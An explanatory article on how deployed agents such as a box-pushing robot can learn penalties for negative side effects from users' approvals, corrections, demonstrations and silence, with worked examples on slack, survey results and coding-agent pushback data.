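# Learning the negative side effects of deployed agents from the feedback of many users

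## What side effects are and why agents must learn about them from users

A negative side effect is an undesired effect of an agent's actions that the agent's model or objective does not represent. An agent is anything that chooses actions to carry out a task it was given, such as a robot, a self-driving car or a piece of software. It can do the task well and still cause damage, because its model or objective leaves that damage out. Researchers in automated planning study how a deployed agent could learn about such damage from the people who live and work around it.

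The stock example in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) is a robot whose only job is to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. A rug lies on the short route, so the robot pushes the box over it and dirties it. This happens because the designers specified time and overlooked the rug, not because anything malfunctioned.

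Planning researchers describe a robot like this with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choice over time. A *state* is a snapshot of whatever the model tracks. In one version of the example, it includes the robot's two grid coordinates and whether the robot is pushing the box, but nothing about the floor. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, such as moving one cell to the left, and the model specifies the probability that it leads to each possible next state. The *task reward* scores each action by how well it serves the task; here every action gets the same penalty for taking one unit of time. A *policy* assigns an action to every state, and the robot computes the policy with the highest expected total reward.

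Suppose the direct route takes 10 moves, three of them over the rug, and the detour takes 14. The robot will take the direct route, and so would a robot with a better planner, because 10 is less than 14. To account for the rug, the robot needs a *penalty function*, a learned function that assigns each action in each state a penalty for its side effects. This function is kept separate from the task reward, so learning about rugs cannot corrupt what the robot has already learned about moving boxes. In their simulations, Saisubramanian and colleagues set the penalty at 5 for each push over a mildly sensitive surface and 10 for each push over a highly sensitive one. At 5 per push, the direct route takes 10 moves and incurs a penalty of 15, while the detour takes 14 moves and incurs no penalty. Whether the robot takes the detour then depends on the slack, the largest loss in task performance that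 it may accept to reduce side effects.

### The event and the price of the event

The formal definitions split a side effect into two functions, and much of the difficulty of learning from many users comes from the difference between them. Write $\zeta$ for a trajectory, a finite sequence of states and actions (one trip across the room, say), and $E$ for the environment. Saisubramanian and colleagues define

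$$N(\zeta, E) \in [0,1]$$

as the probability that a negative side effect occurs when the agent follows $\zeta$ in $E$. They then define the penalty for it as a real number,

$$R_{N,\theta}(\zeta, E),$$

where $\theta$ stands for a user's *tolerance*: how much of a given side effect a particular person accepts, and so how large a penalty that person would assign.

$N$ is a fact about the world. If the box leaves dirt on every pass, then $N = 1$ for any route over that rug, whoever owns it. The same route over a bare floor has $N = 0$. $R$ depends on the person. One owner inherited the rug and would happily wait half an hour to keep it clean, while another plans to throw it out. Both have the same $N$, but they would assign very different penalties without either being mistaken.

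This distinction matters when there is more than one user. If two people disagree about whether the rug got dirty, one of them is wrong, and inspecting the rug will show which. Inspection may not resolve a disagreement about how bad the dirt is. Reports from a thousand similar rooms can sharpen one shared estimate of $N$, but a shared estimate of $R$ also requires deciding whose tolerance counts and how much.

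The split is slightly less clean than the notation suggests. Calling a side effect "negative" is already a judgment, so the dirt counts as a negative side effect only if someone minds it. The neatest fix is probably to let $N$ represent the physical event and set the penalty to zero for an owner who doesn't mind the dirt.

Penalties on whole trajectories are general but awkward to learn. For learning from feedback, Saisubramanian and colleagues consider only "Markovian" side effects, which appear immediately after a single action in a single state, so the penalty attaches to one state and one action. This includes dirt on a rug but not a carpet that wears through after two hundred crossings, because no single crossing does that damage. They also assume that the side effect always follows the action, that it does not stop the agent from finishing its task, and that it is not safety-critical.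 The last restriction is sensible because a method that learns from complaints usually needs something to go wrong first, which is acceptable for a dirty rug but not for a collision.

A side effect is *avoidable* in an environment if at least one policy completes the task with $N = 0$ on every trajectory the policy can produce. Otherwise it is *unavoidable*. For example, a robot can avoid dirtying a rug in the middle of the room by going around it. If the rug runs from wall to wall, there is no clean route for feedback to teach, and the robot can at best learn which parts of the floor matter least.

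The definition leaves out how much the agent must give up to avoid a side effect. The dirt counts as "avoidable" even if the detour is ten times as long as the direct route, though the owner might well prefer some dirt to the wait. Whether a side effect is avoidable also depends on the room as much as on the robot. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) proposes that users change the surroundings instead of the agent. If the owner lays a protective sheet over the rug, the robot's old route becomes harmless without any learning.

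### Why designers cannot write the list in advance

Designers can't anticipate all the damage the robot might do, even if they perhaps should have thought of the rug, because it will work in homes with floors, ornaments and pets they have never seen. The same push can be harmless in one home and destructive in another. Planning researchers have long called the difficulty of writing down all the indirect consequences of an action the *ramification problem*, and the difficulty of writing down all the conditions under which the action works as described the *qualification problem*.

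Side effects are also especially easy to miss because designers keep a model usable by leaving out details, starting with those that have no bearing on the task. The colour of the walls and the material of the floor don't matter for moving boxes, so the designer omits them, and the robot then can't detect damage to walls or floors. Testing the robot on its task won't reveal the gap either, because the boxes still arrive on time.

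Users' preferences are also hard for designers to anticipate. *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, 2021) identifies cultural differences between the development team and the eventual users as one cause of incomplete models. Even a designer who could list every event would have to guess how bad each one is, since that varies with $\theta$.

A collection at Oregon State University includes real cases from commercial products. In one, a Roomba, a household robot vacuum cleaner, chipped paint while it cleaned the floor. In another, from November 2020, an update to Facebook's automated moderation software wrongly blocked advertisements from many small businesses in the United States and Canada. The Facebook case is arguably a plain error at the task, since judging advertisements was the software's job. The Roomba is a clearer example of a side effect because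 it cleaned the floor as asked but damaged the paint in the process.

Some researchers have tried to do without both the list and the users by penalising change itself. *Relative reachability* penalises an agent for making states less reachable than they would be from a baseline, such as the world if the agent had done nothing. *Attainable utility* penalises changes in the agent's ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals. Neither measure contains information about what people want, so both can penalise welcome side effects, such as mopping up a spill, as well as unwelcome ones, such as dirtying a rug.

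Two other proposals restore a limited role for people. Shah and colleagues (2019) infer preferences from the state of a room before the robot starts, assuming that people have already arranged it to suit themselves. An intact vase suggests that somebody wanted it intact, but it is much weaker evidence of how long that person would wait for the robot to go around it. Zhang and colleagues (2018) have the agent treat doubtful features of the environment as locked. The agent asks a human for permission to change them only when it can't find a plan that leaves them all alone. This works well if the rug is already on the agent's list of doubtful features, but if the designers forgot to include it, the agent won't ask about it.

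Saisubramanian and colleagues observe that $N$ is hard to determine at design time, but a user can generally estimate it by watching the agent and its effects. The user is also the best available source of information about their own $\theta$.

### What people say they will tolerate

A survey from the same research group gives some evidence on whether users would bother to help. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein recruited 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and screened them for fluency in English and familiarity with AI systems. They invited 300 to the main survey, all over 30 because earlier research had found older participants less likely to game such studies. After discarding incomplete answers and any finished in under a minute, they analysed 180 responses for each of two domains. Saisubramanian describes what is almost certainly the same survey,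 with the same recruitment figures, but counts 183 valid responses per domain, a negligible difference.

The first domain was a household robot that sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor, which about 77% of respondents said they would tolerate. The second was a self-driving car with two faults. About 88% said they would tolerate a bumpy ride caused by driving fast through potholes, but only 57% would tolerate harsh braking at stop signs, which throws passengers forward. The researchers classed neither fault as safety-critical, yet tolerance differed by about 30 percentage points, so a single setting for "minor side effects" would fit these answers badly.

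People also differed a great deal in their tolerance. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 3.06 for the robot and 3.17 for the car. The 95% confidence interval that Saisubramanian and Zilberstein report for the robot, plus or minus 0.197 with 180 respondents, implies a standard deviation of about 1.35 points. The robot's average and standard deviation are close to the 3 and 1.41 that would result if equal numbers of people had picked each of the five scores. Some of the spread may be careless clicking, and one answer per person isn't enough to separate carelessness from real differences in tolerance. Still, these figures make it hard to conclude that there is a typical user whose tolerance the designers could simply build in.

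About half the respondents in each domain said the side effects would not affect their trust in the system's abilities. Another 34% for the robot and 43% for the car said their trust might suffer if the side effects were not reduced over time. Learning after release has the most to offer this second group.

Respondents were willing to help. Roughly three quarters would put a protective sheet on the surface for the household robot, and more than nine in ten would install a pothole sensor that limits the car's speed. In each domain, a little over 60% of those willing would also pay for the part, at $10 for the sheet and $50 for the sensor. Saisubramanian adds that users were willing to give feedback, which she calls the simplest form of interaction with the system. They would also generally accept somewhat worse task performance, such as a longer route, and more readily from the car than from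 the robot. She suggests this is because human drivers already go out of their way to avoid rough roads.

The respondents were stating their willingness to give feedback on products they had only read about. Agreeing to this on a form takes one click, but correcting a robot that has repeatedly wet the wall takes more effort, so the survey figures probably overstate how many people would do it. The survey also asked people to respond as owners or passengers. In the driving simulations of Saisubramanian and colleagues, the heaviest penalty is for splashing a pedestrian at a puddle. The pedestrian is an affected non-user, a person who bears a side effect but does not operate the agent and whom nobody asks for feedback.

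### From a dirty rug to a different route

Several things have to happen in order before one person's annoyance changes what the agent does. First, the box crosses the rug and leaves a mark. Then somebody has to notice the mark. The owner may be at work and not find it until Friday, or may never find it. Side effects in Saisubramanian's taxonomy range from fully observed to unobserved.

Next, the person who noticed has to report it. Depending on the system, they can do this by withholding approval, stepping in to correct the robot, demonstrating a better route, or sending a message. Many people won't, so silence can mean that the rug is clean, that nobody noticed the dirt, or that somebody noticed and put up with it.

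The system then has to turn each report into a label, a training example that ties a penalty to a particular action in a particular state. "Your robot ruined my rug" does not identify which push did the damage, or whether the problem was the rug or the hour of the day, so the system has to infer these details. With many users, the labels will conflict, so the system also needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that combines several people's judgements into one penalty or one decision. Finally, the agent plans again with the combined penalty. The next morning it pushes the box around the rug, or over it as before if the detour is long and the penalty is low.

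## How one person's feedback becomes a penalty the agent plans with

Suppose the box-pushing robot has a single user, who watches it, answers every question at once and never makes a mistake. The robot still can't plan directly with the answers, because "don't do that" applies to one push in one place, and a planner needs a penalty for every action in every state. In Saisubramanian and colleagues' method, the agent collects labels from the user, fits a statistical model that extends them to situations nobody has judged, and plans again with the predicted penalties. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020), an earlier version of the work, found that different forms of feedback bias the agent in different ways. Those biases enter when the agent turns a reaction into a label.

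### What each reaction turns into

Ideally, the agent would pick an action in a state at random and the user would reply with the exact penalty, such as 5 for a push over the doormat. Few people can give exact penalties reliably. The other forms of feedback only separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, so the agent assigns 0 to the acceptable actions and a fixed penalty $k$ to the rest. Saisubramanian and colleagues set $k$ to the largest penalty in the problem, which was 10.

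With *approval*, the agent still picks the actions at random, but the user only has to say yes or no. A strict user rejects every action that has a side effect, so each one gets a penalty of 10, and the robot treats a scuffed doormat as seriously as a stained heirloom. A lenient user rejects only the severe cases. Milder side effects get a penalty of 0, so the robot treats them as harmless even though the user only tolerated them. People may also struggle to judge one action out of context, since a push to the left might be a mistake or the start of a sensible detour.

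For *corrections*, the robot follows its usual route while the user watches. If it is about to do something unacceptable, the user stops it and specifies another action. The replacement gets a penalty of 0, every other action in that state gets 10, and any action the user lets pass gets 0. Suppose the robot is just to the left of the rug and can push the box in four directions. The user stops it from pushing right and has it push up instead. The robot records right, down and left as harmful, even if going down would also have avoided the rug. The rule is also wrong when every available action does damage, because the user picks the least harmful one and the robot records it as harmless.

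An agent can infer less from the same intervention. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) treats a correction as a comparison between the corrected behaviour and the behaviour it replaced. In the example, the agent would learn that up was better than right, but nothing about down or left. The method also compares the robot's behaviour at different moments before the intervention, because the timing of the intervention is informative too. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) lets people correct a robot by moving either the robot or objects in the scene. An owner who rolls up the rug arguably shows the problem more clearly than one who shoves the robot aside.

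A user can also give *demonstrations* by doing the whole task a few times. The agent uses these to learn penalties rather than to imitate the user. In each state the demonstrations reach, it assigns its own action a penalty of 10 if the user acted differently and 0 if the user did the same. The agent therefore treats every difference as evidence of a side effect. If the owner walks to the left of the table out of habit, the robot will conclude that its own route on the right does damage. It also learns nothing about states that the demonstrations don't reach.

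*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) adds two more forms of feedback, *ranking* and *gaze*. For ranking, the agent offers two actions in the same state and the user picks the safer one. The agent then labels the chosen action acceptable and the other unacceptable. If both are safe or both are unsafe, the choice is arbitrary and one of the labels must be wrong. For example, if a user has to choose between two routes that would both dirty the rug, the robot learns that one of them is acceptable.

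Gaze feedback does not require the user to answer a question. The system records where the user is looking and labels an action acceptable if its outcome lies in the average direction of the user's gaze, and unacceptable otherwise. This is plausible for someone playing a video game, who looks where they want to go, and Anand and Saisubramanian use recordings of Atari players. It is much less plausible for an owner watching a robot push a box towards a vase, because the owner will probably stare at the vase, and the system would then label hitting it as acceptable.

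Facial expressions are ambiguous in similar ways. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, point out that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. A reaction can also come well after an event or in anticipation of it. They filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi whose earnings determined the viewers' own pay. Six of the researchers tried to rank three kinds of event from best to worst by watching the faces, without knowing what the events were. Five did better than chance on average, but only one did so by a statistically reliable margin. A neural network trained on the recordings could also infer something about the ranking. But the viewers were reacting to how well the taxi was earning money. A side effect is harder to read from a face, since a viewer may be pleased about the task and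 annoyed about the rug at the same moment.

Most of these false inferences come from the labelling rule, so even a perfectly careful user would not prevent them. The simplest remedy is to ask the user for slightly more information. Anand and Saisubramanian include "annotated" versions of approval and corrections, in which the user also says whether the damage was mild or severe. The agent can then distinguish a penalty of 5 from one of 10, but an annotated correction still does not establish whether untried actions were harmful.

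### From a few labels to every state

The agent next has to guess the penalty for actions the user never judged. Saisubramanian and colleagues use a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees that sort examples by their features. For the box-pushing task, the only state features they use are whether the robot is pushing the box and what kind of surface it is on. Because the robot's position is not a feature, a label from one patch of rug applies to every patch of the same type, including patches in rooms the robot has never entered.

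Without this step, the owner would have to complain about every square of the rug separately. But the step also spreads mistakes just as widely. If a correction wrongly marks a push over bare floor as harmful, the penalty for pushing over bare floor goes up everywhere until enough correct labels outweigh the wrong one.

The features also have to include whatever causes the damage. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the surface type, leaving only whether the robot was pushing the box, the robot became worse at avoiding side effects. The rug example shows why. The direct route takes 10 pushes, three of them over the rug at a penalty of 5 each. Without the surface type, the model can't distinguish these three pushes from the other seven, so the best it can do is predict the average penalty, 1.5 per push. By that estimate, the direct route incurs a penalty of 15 and the clean 14-push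 detour incurs 21. Because the robot has learned to penalize all pushing, the route over the rug now looks better in both length and penalty.

More feedback wouldn't help, because the extra labels would conflict in the same way. The same problem arises when the damage depends on a sequence of actions rather than a single one. In the driving simulation, the agent again did worse when the researchers removed the features for puddles and nearby pedestrians and kept only the car's speed.

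This limitation matters because designers tend to leave out details like the floor surface. The method works for a robot that can detect the rug but hasn't learned that anyone cares about it. If the robot can't distinguish the rug from the floor, someone has to add a sensor or a feature before it can learn from the owner's complaints.

### Task first, side effects second

Once the agent has a penalty for every action, it tries to minimise both the time the task takes and the side-effect penalty. Saisubramanian and colleagues rank these objectives *lexicographically*, meaning that the task comes first and side effects second. They also allow some slack, so the agent can take somewhat longer on the task to reduce side effects. Without slack, it would consider side effects only when choosing between policies that are equally good at the task.

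Let $V_1^*(s_0)$ be the best expected task reward the agent can achieve from its starting state $s_0$, and let $V_1^{\pi}(s_0)$ be the expected task reward under some policy $\pi$. For a slack of $\delta$, the agent may use any policy that satisfies

$$V_1^{\pi}(s_0) \geq V_1^*(s_0) - \delta,$$

and among these it chooses the one with the lowest expected side-effect penalty. If two policies tie on the penalty, it takes the one that is better at the task.

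Suppose the robot in the rug example can also take a 12-move route that crosses a corner of the rug.

| Route | Moves | Pushes over the rug | Penalty at 5 per push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 3 | 15 |
| Corner | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Detour | 14 | 0 | 0 |

With a slack of 0 or 1, the robot can take only the direct route. With a slack of 2 or 3, it can take the corner route and does, because 5 is less than 15. It needs a slack of at least 4 to keep the rug clean.

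Saisubramanian and colleagues give a procedure for finding that minimum. The planner first solves the task as usual, and the solution has a cost of 10. It then disables every action that has a side effect and solves the task again, and the new solution has a cost of 14. The minimum slack is the difference, 4. If the rug runs from wall to wall, disabling those actions leaves no solution, and the procedure returns infinity. A person has to choose the slack in that case, or if the calculated value is more than they are willing to accept.

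They prove that the result is the true minimum if the planner finds optimal solutions and knows which actions cause side effects. An agent that has learned from feedback knows only approximately which actions cause them. If it has wrongly learned from a correction that harmless actions are harmful, the planner disables too many actions and the estimate can be too high, or even infinite. If a lenient user has let mild damage pass, the estimate can be too low for the agent to avoid that damage.

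The general framework that Saisubramanian and colleagues build on enforces the slack $\delta$ one action at a time. In each state, it allows only actions that lose at most $(1-\gamma)\delta$ compared with the best action for the task, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. This guarantees that the total loss stays within $\delta$, but it is stricter than necessary. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the value in their experiments, and a slack of 4, no single action may lose more than 0.2. The robot's first step sideways makes the trip at least two moves longer, a loss of about 1.2 after discounting, so the planner would rule out the detour. A slack of 4 is enough only if the planner applies it to the whole trip.

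The main alternative is for the robot to minimise a weighted sum, the number of moves plus $w$ times the penalty, with the weight $w$ fixed in advance. For the three routes in the table, it would go direct if $w$ is below 0.2, clip the corner if $w$ is between 0.2 and 0.4, and take the detour if $w$ is above 0.4. Whoever chooses $w$ has to decide how many extra seconds the robot should spend to avoid dirtying a patch of rug. If a later version of the software scores the same dirt at 10 instead of 5, the old weight may produce a different route, while a slack of 4 still produces the detour.

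A weighted sum also puts no fixed limit on the delay. With $w = 1$, the robot would accept up to 15 extra moves to avoid the three pushes over the rug, and up to 30 if each push carried a penalty of 10. A weighted sum can also miss reasonable compromises. If the corner route crossed two squares of rug instead of one, the robot would choose it with a slack of 2 but not with any value of $w$, because either the direct route or the detour would always score better.

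But slack also has a serious weakness, because the limit ignores how bad the damage is. With a slack of 1, the robot takes the direct route whether the penalty for each push over the rug is 5 or 5,000. It will also use up all its slack for a tiny improvement. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe an agent that raises its slack from 25% to 50% of the task's value and reduces the penalty by only three units, which many users would not consider worthwhile. Slack suits users who can say how long they are prepared to wait but can't put a number on the damage to the rug. Users who can put a number on it may well prefer the weighted sum.

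### What the simulations found

In their 2022 experiments, Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the whole sequence on two simulated tasks, pushing a box and driving a car that splashes water if it goes through puddles at high speed. They used five versions of each task on 15×15 grids, with the same penalties of 5 and 10 as before, and averaged the results over 100 trials of planning and execution. The agent could ask up to 7,000 questions of an oracle, a stand-in for the human that has the correct information.

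Corrections needed the fewest samples when the side effects were avoidable. The researchers attribute this to the user prescribing an acceptable action in each state, so the agent learns what to do as well as what to avoid. Users also give corrections along the route the agent was already going to take, where a wrong penalty matters most. The results may slightly overstate the advantage of corrections, because the main measure was the side-effect penalty. An agent that wrongly avoids harmless actions does no worse on this measure as long as it has enough slack to go around them.

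Random questions with exact answers and strict approval both reduced side effects considerably within 500 samples. Lenient approval did worse because the agent never learned about mild side effects. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but a larger budget did not always improve the results, because the demonstrations contained too few examples of harmful actions and none from states off the demonstrated path. Sometimes the demonstrated route also exceeded the agent's slack, so the agent could not take it even though it avoided side effects.

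The ranking of the feedback methods changed when the researchers made side effects unavoidable in the box-pushing task. Strict approval did worse, because an agent that gives all damage the same penalty can't pick the least bad option. Demonstrations did as well as the other methods. As the minimum slack was infinite, the researchers set the slack to 15% of the task's expected cost, because the avoidable problems had typically needed no more than that. This is fairly little compared with the 40% needed in the rug example. Where the minimum was finite, the penalty tended to rise when the researchers cut the slack below it, to as little as 40% of the minimum.

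The agent also learned without a person by trying random actions in a simulator, with a probability of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 at each step. At all three settings, it learned enough to reduce side effects after a reasonable number of episodes. But a designer has to program the penalties into the simulator first, so this method assumes most of the original problem is already solved.

For comparison, the researchers tested relative reachability, which uses a weighted sum. They had to adapt the method because its original assumptions did not hold in their setting. The adapted version did poorly with penalties learned from random questions, whatever the budget, but sometimes came close to the best possible result with perfect knowledge of the penalties. These results suggest that this version is sensitive to errors in the learned penalties, but they are weak evidence against weighted sums in general.

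These were also easy learning problems, with only six combinations of state features: three surface types, with the robot either pushing or not. Even so, some methods needed hundreds of answers. At ten seconds per answer, 500 questions would take almost an hour and a half, and 7,000 would take more than 19 hours. A method that asks one person this many questions needs to choose them better.

### Choosing where to ask and how

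In Anand and Saisubramanian's method, *adaptive feedback selection*, the agent chooses which states to ask about and what form of feedback to request. It first groups states with similar features. In a simulated city, for example, the groups are concrete, grass, and grass with a puddle. In each round, the agent samples at least one state from every group and takes more from the groups where the user's latest feedback differed most from what the agent had predicted.

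The measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{l} p(l) \log \frac{p(l)}{q(l)}$$

Here $l$ runs over the three labels (no side effect, mild and severe). $p(l)$ is the share of actions in a state that have label $l$ according to the feedback so far, and $q(l)$ is the share that the model predicted before the latest feedback. The divergence is zero when the shares match and grows as they differ more.

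The later journal version, *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026), works through an example state with four actions. The agent had predicted that all four were safe, so $q = (1, 0, 0)$. The user then labelled one of them severe, so $p = (0.75, 0, 0.25)$. The agent responds to this mismatch by asking more about similar states. As written, however, the formula gives infinity here, because it divides 0.25 by a predicted share of zero. Any working program has to replace such zeros with small positive numbers.

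Comparing shares also ignores which action was harmful. Suppose the user says that pushing right is severe and the other three actions are safe, while the model predicts that pushing left is severe and the other three are safe. Both distributions are $(0.75, 0, 0.25)$ and the divergence is zero, although the model is wrong about two of the four actions. The agent would have no reason to ask about that state again.

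After choosing the states, the agent chooses a form of feedback. It needs two facts about the user for each form $f$: the probability $\psi(f)$ that the user will respond, and the cost $C(f)$ of responding in time or effort. It then picks the form with the highest value of

$$\frac{\psi(f)}{V_f \, C(f)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f + \epsilon}},$$

where $t$ is the number of the current round, $n_f$ is the number of times the user has given that form of feedback, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The square root is a bonus for forms that the agent has rarely received, so that it doesn't settle on one too early.

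$V_f$ measures how far the model's predictions still are from the user's feedback after the model has trained on that feedback. Lower values are better, so the formula divides by $V_f$. Anand and Saisubramanian's 2024 paper confusingly calls it the "information gain" of a form of feedback, which would mean that the formula favours the least informative form. *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, their workshop paper from the same year, instead calls it the "information divergence" and explains that lower values are better. $V_f$ also starts at zero in their algorithm, so a program must avoid dividing by zero in the first round.

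As a made-up example, suppose the user answers 90% of approval requests at a cost of 1, and approval leaves a divergence of 0.5. The first term is then $0.9 / (0.5 \times 1) = 1.8$. If the user answers only 60% of requests for corrections, at a cost of 3, but corrections leave a divergence of 0.1, the first term is $0.6 / (0.1 \times 3) = 2$. Before the bonus is added, the agent therefore slightly prefers corrections despite their higher cost.

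A small $V_f$ doesn't necessarily mean the agent has learned much. If the agent asks for approval of ten pushes over bare floor, the user will approve them all, as the model had already predicted. The divergence will be close to zero, so approval will look like an excellent form of feedback even though it has taught the agent nothing. The bonus for rarely used forms probably limits this problem.

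Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method in four simulations, where it did about as well as the alternatives or better. The alternatives included always asking for the least demanding form of feedback, always asking for the form most likely to get a response, and choosing at random which states to ask about. When they tested single forms of feedback, corrections again needed the fewest samples. Combining two forms generally helped, but demonstrations worked better before corrections in one task and after them in another. This is a good reason to let the agent choose the form of feedback as it goes along.

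The method adds the task reward and the learned penalty with equal weights and does not use slack, so nothing limits how much worse the agent can do at its task. In the city simulation, where side effects were unavoidable, the average cost of reaching the goal was 36.11 for an agent that ignored side effects and 49.18 with adaptive feedback selection. An agent that knew the true penalties had a cost of 51.37, so most of the increase was probably needed to cause less damage. Anand and Saisubramanian describe the 36% increase as not substantial, but a user in a hurry might disagree.

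In three of the four simulations, a program generated the feedback by choosing a safe action, usually one that was also good for the task. The fourth, an Atari game, used recorded play and eye movements. Anand and Saisubramanian assumed throughout that any feedback given was immediate and accurate.

### Thirty people and a robot arm

The 2026 journal version adds a study in which 30 people, aged 18 to 72, taught a real robot arm. The arm had to deliver a plush toy and a rigid white box to their bins without hitting the objects in between, some of which were fragile. Participants gave approvals and rankings on a screen, and corrections and demonstrations by physically moving the arm. They first practised each form of feedback and rated how likely they would be to respond to it and how much effort it took. These ratings gave the robot estimates of $\psi$ and $C$.

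Each participant then trained the robot under four conditions, whose order varied between participants. One condition used an earlier method by Ghosal and colleagues (2023), which chooses the form of feedback based on an estimate of how reliably the person answers. The other three used the full adaptive method and two restricted versions of it. Participants rated their workload from 1 to 7 and the robot's competence from 1 to 9.

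| How the robot chose its questions | Average penalty | Workload | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive states and forms | 3.83 | 2.34 | 7.04 |
| Method of Ghosal and colleagues | 5.00 | 2.64 | 6.68 |
| Adaptive states, demonstrations only | 10.50 | 2.56 | 5.88 |
| Random states, adaptive forms | 11.55 | 2.26 | 5.88 |

The average penalty was three times as high with random states as with the adaptive method, even though the robot could still choose the form of feedback. Relying on demonstrations alone was almost as bad. The adaptive method's advantage over the method of Ghosal and colleagues is much less certain. The gap is 1.17 points and the standard error of the adaptive method's average is 1.21, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

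The evidence on effort is also mixed. Participants found approval significantly less demanding than demonstrations, with average workloads of 2.11 and 2.62. But across the four conditions, workload differed significantly only between the version with random states and the method of Ghosal and colleagues. The full adaptive method had a lower average workload than Ghosal and colleagues' method, but the difference was not significant.

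The researchers had also decided in advance what counted as damage. Hitting a fragile object was mild if the arm was carrying the toy and severe if it was carrying the box. The participants had seen examples of safe and harmful movements. They received a $15 gift card for a session of about an hour, and the robot prompted them whenever it needed an answer. The study shows that a robot can learn a known set of penalties from one attentive person at a time. It did not test whether people would volunteer the same information at home or agree about what counts as severe.

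## What users of deployed agents report and what they miss

The 30 people who trained the robot arm watched every movement and answered whenever the robot asked. A deployed agent rarely has such an audience. It receives a few complaints and a great deal of silence, and the value of the silence depends on the *report rate*, the chance that a side effect leads to a report:

$$r = v \times q$$

Here $v$ is the chance that someone notices the side effect, and $q$ is the chance that they then report it. If the owner notices one in five marks on the rug and reports half of those, the report rate is $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$.

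An owner who notices half the marks but mentions only one in five of those produces the same report rate. A one-tap complaint button that raised $q$ to 1 would lift this owner's rate to 0.5, but it would lift the rate of the owner who rarely looks at the rug to only 0.2. A photo of the floor sent by the robot would help that owner more.

The report rate can't be worked out from the number of reports alone. Three complaints in 1,000 runs could come from 30 side effects at a report rate of 0.1 or from 300 at a rate of 0.01. To measure the rate, someone has to detect side effects independently of the reports, for example by inspecting the rug after a sample of runs, and then count how many of those side effects led to a complaint.

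### How much silence is worth

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of $p = 0.2$ that pushing the box over a certain rug is harmful. If it is, every run does damage and the report rate is 0.1. If it isn't, nobody complains. After one silent run, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)} = \frac{0.18}{0.98} \approx 0.18.$$

One silent run is therefore almost worthless as evidence. For $n$ independent silent runs, $(1-r)^n$ replaces $(1-r)$, and after twenty of them the probability falls to about 0.03. The results depend heavily on the report rate:

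| Report rate | After 1 silent run | After 20 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

If nobody can see the harm, $v$ is 0 and the probability stays at 0.2 no matter how long users stay silent. Silence is also weaker evidence when the harm is rare. If the push damages the rug in only one run in a hundred and the report rate is 0.1, the chance of a complaint is 0.001 per run.

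The calculation also depends on the runs being independent. Suppose any damage is equally likely to be under the rug, where nobody will ever see it, or on top, where the report rate is 0.2. The average report rate is still 0.1, and one silent run still lowers the probability of harm to 0.18. But after twenty silent runs the probability is 0.11 instead of 0.03, and it barely falls further, because more silence only makes it more likely that any damage is under the rug. Twenty silent runs with the same inattentive owner pose a similar problem. Twenty silent runs in different homes are better evidence, as long as the harm would be visible in some of them.

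Missing reports also make the penalties that an agent learns too low. Suppose the system records a penalty of 5 for each push over the rug that draws a complaint and 0 for each push that doesn't. At a report rate of 0.1, the average label is 0.5, so the learned penalty for the direct route, which has three pushes over the rug, is 1.5 instead of 15. A robot with a slack of 4 still takes the 14-move detour, because the detour has no penalty. A robot that adds moves and penalties with equal weight goes straight over the rug, because the direct route's 10 moves and 1.5 penalty total 11.5, which is less than 14.

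Slack stops helping when some side effects are easier to notice than others. Suppose the detour crosses a metal strip that rattles, which deserves a penalty of 2. Somebody complains every time, so the robot learns the full penalty. If it has learned a penalty of 1.5 for the rug and has to choose between these two routes, it will dirty the rug to avoid the rattle.

### What users of coding agents object to

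Some of the best evidence on how people react to agents in real work comes from programming. Coding agents use large language models to read files, edit code and run commands at a user's request. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 real sessions with these agents from more than 700 public software projects. The September 2026 version contains over 229,000 user messages.

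In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. A turn is one user message and the work the agent does in response. These sessions made up about 69% of the collection. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, which left most of the checking to users.

The logs record interruptions directly, but pushback has to be inferred from users' messages. A small language model read each message along with the conversation before it, and labelled it as a correction, a rejection, a failure report or no pushback. On 100 messages that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, the model picked the same category as they did 67% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 89% of the time. On whether a message was pushback at all, the model agreed with them 79% of the time,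 and they agreed with each other 94% of the time.

With an error rate of 21%, the true share of pushback could be anywhere from about 25%, if every error were a false alarm, to about 67%, if every error were a miss. The errors presumably go in both directions, so the true share is probably much closer to 45.7% than to either extreme. But Baumann and colleagues warn against taking the labels at face value.

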